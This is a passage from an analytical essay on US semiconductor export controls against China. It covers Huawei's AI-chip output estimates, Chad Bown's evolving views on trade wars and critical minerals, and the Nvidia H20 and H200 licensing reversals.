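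Other evidence suggests that the damage has not spread as far as critics feared. In 2020 the industry warned of a cycle of lost sales and shrinking research, a worst case that CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls a "death spiral." But the paper notes that the New York Fed researchers found stable capital spending at the affected companies. It also cites a report by Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington research group, in which US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell only 8 percent, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion, even though the controls specifically targeted them.

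The export figure leaves out machines that US companies build in other countries, and exports can stay stable while their share of a growing market falls, which was Paul Triolo's complaint. Still, US chip companies were spending far more on research in 2025 than before the controls. The New York Fed study shows a real loss for particular suppliers, but so far there is little sign of the spiral.

### How many AI chips can China make?

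Bown and Wang leave open whether the controls slow China, and estimates of Huawei's production are the best test. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer study by the research group Epoch AI, which treats Huawei as a proxy for China's progress. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate.

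Some accounts overstate the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

Epoch AI traces the gap to two things that the controls withhold, which is better evidence of their effect than a simple comparison of the two companies. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can. Huawei also cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, though this projection depends on how fast Chinese memory makers expand.

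The same estimates show China replacing foreign technology with its own. Half of the chips Huawei plans for 2026 are a model that probably uses a slower type of memory, which the Chinese company CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei also shrank its processors, probably because SMIC wastes fewer when they are small. Bown and Wang expected this kind of work on the bottleneck. But some of the apparent domestic progress reflects leakage of foreign parts. About a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC.

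Chinese demand for domestic AI chips has grown faster than Chinese factories' output. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei has customers waiting, as the first half of the mechanism predicts, but it lacks the capacity to supply them.

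The shortage is also visible in data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than the Huawei site.

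None of this measures the quality of Chinese AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* (November 2026), host Rebecca Patterson points out that China has the talent, data and electricity it needs, along with strong AI models that anyone can download. But it cannot make advanced chips at scale.

Huawei's figures also exclude the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power that China rents abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year. The forecast dates from October, before the new rule on remote access. The controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced chips, as Bown and Wang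 judged. But for the next few years, Chinese AI companies may depend more on the chips Washington lets them buy or rent than on those Huawei can make.

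## How have Bown's views changed in his work of 2025 and 2026?

In 2020 Bown wrote mainly about what China buys from US chip companies. His recent work is more about what other countries buy from China, and what happens when China stops selling it. In a 2026 interview about the book he wrote with Soumaya Keynes, he told The Wire China that there is "absolutely justification to fight a trade war with China." Bown counts subsidies and other domestic policies as part of a trade war, so a government could fight one without restricting chip exports, and his statement is not an endorsement of chip controls.

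### Why he changed his mind about China

Bown described the change in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *How to Win a Trade War* (2026). He pointed to two Chinese policies. Made in China 2025, an industrial policy announced in 2015, set market-share targets for sectors that the government wanted to dominate. Bown admitted that he did not see its importance at the time. The second policy was "dual circulation", a strategy that President Xi Jinping set out in 2020. As Bown describes it, other countries would depend on China for their supply chains, while China would not depend on them.

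Bown told Krugman that trade between countries "fundamentally requires a willingness to be interdependent". When two countries need each other's goods, both lose from a cutoff, so neither has much reason to start one. If only one depends on the other, only the other can use the threat of a cutoff. In a podcast with Michael Klein (2026), also called *How to Win a Trade War*, Bown said the results had followed the policy. China's exports boomed, its imports grew more slowly, and in 2025 it cut off goods that other countries needed.

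Dual circulation can also be read as a more defensive policy. Xi gave his speech in the year that Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, which gave any Chinese official good reason to distrust foreign suppliers. Bown can reply that Made in China 2025 came before the cutoff, but that does not show how much the controls strengthened China's ambition. The alternative policy Bown had raised in 2020, keeping China dependent on US chips while withholding the machines to make them, was also a plan for one-sided dependence, in the United States' favor.

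### What this implies for chip controls

Bown's new view of China is a reason to buy less from China, or at least to have other suppliers ready. Chip controls don't help with either, because they restrict what the United States sells. Stopping Nvidia's exports, for example, does not increase magnet production outside China.

The new view supports the usual reply to worries about indigenization, that China was seeking self-sufficiency anyway. But an example that Bown gave Klein is evidence against that reply. It comes from TechInsights, a research company that takes smartphones apart to see what is in them. Huawei, which is barred from buying Western chips, basically uses Chinese ones. Its Chinese rivals Oppo and Vivo can still buy either, and they use mainly Western technology even though their government is "pleading" with them to buy domestic chips.

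This fits Bown and Wang's argument that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. The comparison is imperfect, because Huawei designs its own chips and would probably use many of them in any case. Bown calls the evidence anecdotal and says the pattern may change.

When The Wire China asked directly about chip controls, only Keynes answered, so her answer should not be attributed to Bown. She took seriously the argument of Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Chinese engineers help improve US chips by reporting problems, and that Nvidia's Chinese competitors will get that help instead if Nvidia leaves the market. But she said that computing power is a real constraint on China and that she had seen no evidence of side effects large enough to outweigh this, so she was "more in favor of the export controls".

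*What Every Country Needs to Survive a Trade War*, the two authors' summary of the book, is written in Keynes's voice and makes a related point with a historical example. In the late 1800s Britain controlled much of the world's telegraph network and used it to spy on other governments. Germany had a strong incentive to replace that network, so it laid its own cables and promoted wireless radio. Britain pressed other countries to block the cables, intercepted the wireless messages, and cut the cables when war began, and Germany's effort failed. The example shows that a restriction can push a rival to look for alternatives without the rival finding them, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

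Bown's comments on cars come closest to his 2020 position, which accepted blunt security restrictions in principle if nothing narrower would work. The United States bans imports of internet-connected cars with Chinese software or hardware, since someone might disable them remotely. Bown told Klein that if no technical fix can prevent this, a ban may be the best available policy. Keynes would rather look for a technical test, and worries that the same logic could extend to smartphones. The import ban doesn't take customers in China away from US companies, so Bown's support for it is weak evidence of his views on chip export controls.

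### Minerals as retaliation

China limited exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, after the Netherlands joined the US equipment controls. In February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that further limits were likely, including on rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. It expected each round to be "more damaging and difficult to offset".

The most direct exchange came that autumn. According to Camba (2026), the Trump administration extended its chip rules to foreign affiliates on 29 September, and ten days later China announced new licensing requirements for rare-earth oxides, metals and magnet products. After emergency talks in Busan, South Korea, the two governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year.

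In 2020, Bown stressed costs that fell mostly on companies that lost Chinese customers. Retaliation also hurts companies that never sold chips to China. Bown told The Wire China that a cutoff of legacy chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, nearly shut down carmakers in the United States and elsewhere in 2025. Such losses would not show up in the New York Fed study of US suppliers, which followed the companies whose Chinese customers were under US controls.

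Weapons makers are exposed too. *Supply Chains, National Security, and the Limits of Industrial Policy* (libertylensecon) cites data from the analytics company Govini showing that 78 percent of US weapons systems have parts that contain at least one of five minerals China restricted in 2024 and 2025. Rauh (2026), in a presentation at the Hoover Institution, describes the same 78 percent as "at risk". But a system that contains one of these minerals isn't necessarily at risk, since a missile may need only a little gallium, which a stockpile could supply for years.

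Rauh also reports that a new US mine takes 29 years to reach production. Krugman pointed out, though, that other countries have rare-earth deposits but not the industry to process them, so the time needed to build refineries may matter more.

The chip controls did not cause all of this. The United States also raised tariffs steeply in 2025, and Keynes told Klein that China had learned in Trump's first term that retaliating with tariffs was too weak. China would probably have restricted its mineral exports even without the chip controls. Still, any new chip control now risks retaliation through minerals, which hardly came up in the debate over Huawei.

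China's restrictions also give its customers a reason to find other suppliers, as US controls do. Keynes told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped*, that the United States was working "extremely energetically" to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

### Promises between allies

Bown (2025), *How Export Restrictions Threaten Economic Security*, starts from the fear of such cutoffs. According to its abstract, this fear explains part of the recent turn to subsidies and tariffs. Governments want to move supply chains out of risky countries in the short term and keep them in their new locations over the long term.

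Getting chip companies to use different suppliers can be harder than getting new factories built. Bown told Klein that US tax credits under the CHIPS Act had helped bring new chip factories to the United States, where TSMC, Intel and Samsung can now make the most advanced chips. Yet Nvidia and AMD kept using TSMC because the policy gave them no reason to try another supplier. Bown also judges subsidies differently now. Economists used to ask mainly whether a subsidy made an industry more productive, and he thinks they must also ask whether it keeps a country that might cut off supplies from controlling production.

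Sharing this work would cost allies less than each building everything at home. One country could refine minerals while another made chips. But each would then depend on partners, who can also stop exports. Bown therefore concludes that even "modest forms of international cooperation" require allies to limit their use of export restrictions against each other.

The dispute between Japan and South Korea over chemicals, which Bown discussed in 2020, was a small example of the problem. Such a promise would leave the United States free to control exports to China, but it would be hard to reconcile with measures like the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered friendly countries.

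### A bargain with China

In *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, Bown (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. He suggests that the United States and China "cooperate" over how they become less dependent on each other. Both governments want this, and in 2025 each pursued it without telling the other what it was doing. According to the abstract, the resulting tariffs and export restrictions caused shortages that nearly forced carmakers around the world to stop production.

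His model is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. GATT negotiations were based on reciprocity. If one country cut a tariff, letting its partner sell another $1 billion of cars, the partner would make a concession of similar value, perhaps on wheat. If the first country later broke its promise, the second could withdraw its own concession.

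In the GATT, each country gained sales abroad. In Bown's bargain, China would instead accept a smaller share of the critical minerals market it now dominates, and the United States would do the same in technology. *US-China cooperative interdependence*, a Peterson Institute briefing edited by Noland, adds that they would do this "without sabotaging each other".

For China, this would presumably mean letting other countries build their own mineral industries. Bown complained to Krugman that China was "actively trying to prevent us from diversifying", and said it now requires its battery companies to get permission before sharing technology with Europeans. The matching US concession is harder to identify. The abstract lists no products or quantities, and the most valuable thing the United States could offer is access to the chipmaking equipment its controls withhold.

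In the GATT, the threat of losing a concession helps make both sides keep their commitments. That threat would be weaker here, because a country can raise a tariff again in a day but can't take back a working refinery or a lithography machine that Chinese engineers have learned to build. Each side would also have less to fear from breaking the deal as it became less dependent on the other. Small steps, each conditional on the one before, would reduce the problem. But if China finished building its new chip industry first, it could keep that industry and start restricting minerals again.

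The United States also doesn't own everything it would be offering. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to agree as well.

Bown and Keynes seem aware that any deal would be hard. In a joint *New York Times* article, quoted in *Trade War Games (Review of How To Win a Trade War)*, they say a deal must take account of China's refusal to change its economic model, the leverage on both sides, and the interests of other countries. They suggest giving up on a permanent settlement for now and "resetting expectations at least once a year". Frequent reviews would suit a deal that relies on threats that weaken over time, but would leave companies unsure where to invest.

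### The reversals on Nvidia's chips

While Bown was working out these ideas, the Trump administration made a cruder bargain. In July 2025, a few months after it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, it signalled that it would grant them as part of a trade truce with China. In August, it added a condition that the government would receive 15 percent of the chip's sales. According to Fortune (2025), the semiconductor researcher Ray Wang saw this as an add-on, an "opportunity to raise government revenue". NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AMD's MI308.

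Nvidia said later that month that it might sell up to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased (Fortune, 2025). The government's share of $5 billion would have been $750 million. But Nvidia left those sales out of its forecast.

Washington then licensed the H200, a more powerful processor, but in July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then, China was restricting the chips itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

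On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) presented this as a sign that the licensing agreement between the two governments was in doubt. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips during the quarter and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast.

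Bown does not comment on the H20 or the revenue share in his interviews with Krugman, Klein, The Wire China or Lichtenberg. The H20 sales resemble the alternative he raised in 2020, since the United States sold China a chip less advanced than the best while still withholding advanced chipmaking equipment. But three things had changed since then.

First, an H20 is more dangerous than a phone chip because it adds directly to the computing power that the later controls are meant to limit. Revenue from Chinese sales also matters less. Bown's alternative relied on it to pay for US research, but Sobolik, who supports strict controls, points out that the controls don't seem to be doing Nvidia material harm. A 15 percent levy would also have taken some of that research money.

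The third change is that the Chinese government now limits purchases. The 2020 idea assumed that Chinese companies would keep buying good US chips if Washington let them. Oppo and Vivo still do, but Beijing has limited purchases of the H200 even though Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage now to be less dependent later, as one would expect from Bown's reading of dual circulation. Washington's reversals must have strengthened the case for doing so.

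### Should the United States trade away security controls?

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the revenue deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls" (Fortune 2025). The logic is that a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous if it would help China's army, and if the chip would not help, the United States had no security reason to block the sale.

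Bargaining also weakens controls that are not being negotiated. The Dutch government gave up some of ASML's sales because Washington said security required it. The Dutch have less reason to keep doing so if Washington relaxes its own limits in exchange for money or a trade truce. If China wins concessions by withholding rare earths, it has good reason to withhold them again.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chip controls can achieve so much in any case, because AI capability changes quickly and China will find a way round any single restriction. It recommends adding limits on computing power and on access to AI models, and enforcing them with allies.

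Rhodium Group's scenarios give some idea of how much a deal might reduce the US advantage in computing power. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. With strict enforcement and no H200 licences, the US advantage in 2030 is 17-fold if China struggles to expand its own chip production and fivefold if it succeeds. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent US chips through large US cloud providers, those advantages fall to fivefold and threefold. So a deal reduces the US advantage most if Chinese factories do badly. These figures leave out the minerals that China might withhold in response to strict enforcement.

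The best argument for negotiating is that the two sets of restrictions are already linked. The Busan truce suspended both. A government that refuses to discuss its controls still has to obtain magnets for its car and weapons factories.

Bown has not answered the objection directly, but his work contains part of an answer. In his 2020 model, a control is the best policy only when exports cause real harm, and by that standard a fee is no reason to change it. Under his 2026 proposal, each side would gain security by becoming less exposed to the other's cutoffs, whereas the H20 deal brought the Treasury revenue. Such an exchange is reasonable for minerals and legacy chips, where both countries mainly fear a shortage. It is much harder to defend for advanced chips, because the United States wants to keep China behind in them, and helping China become less dependent would defeat the purpose of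 the controls.
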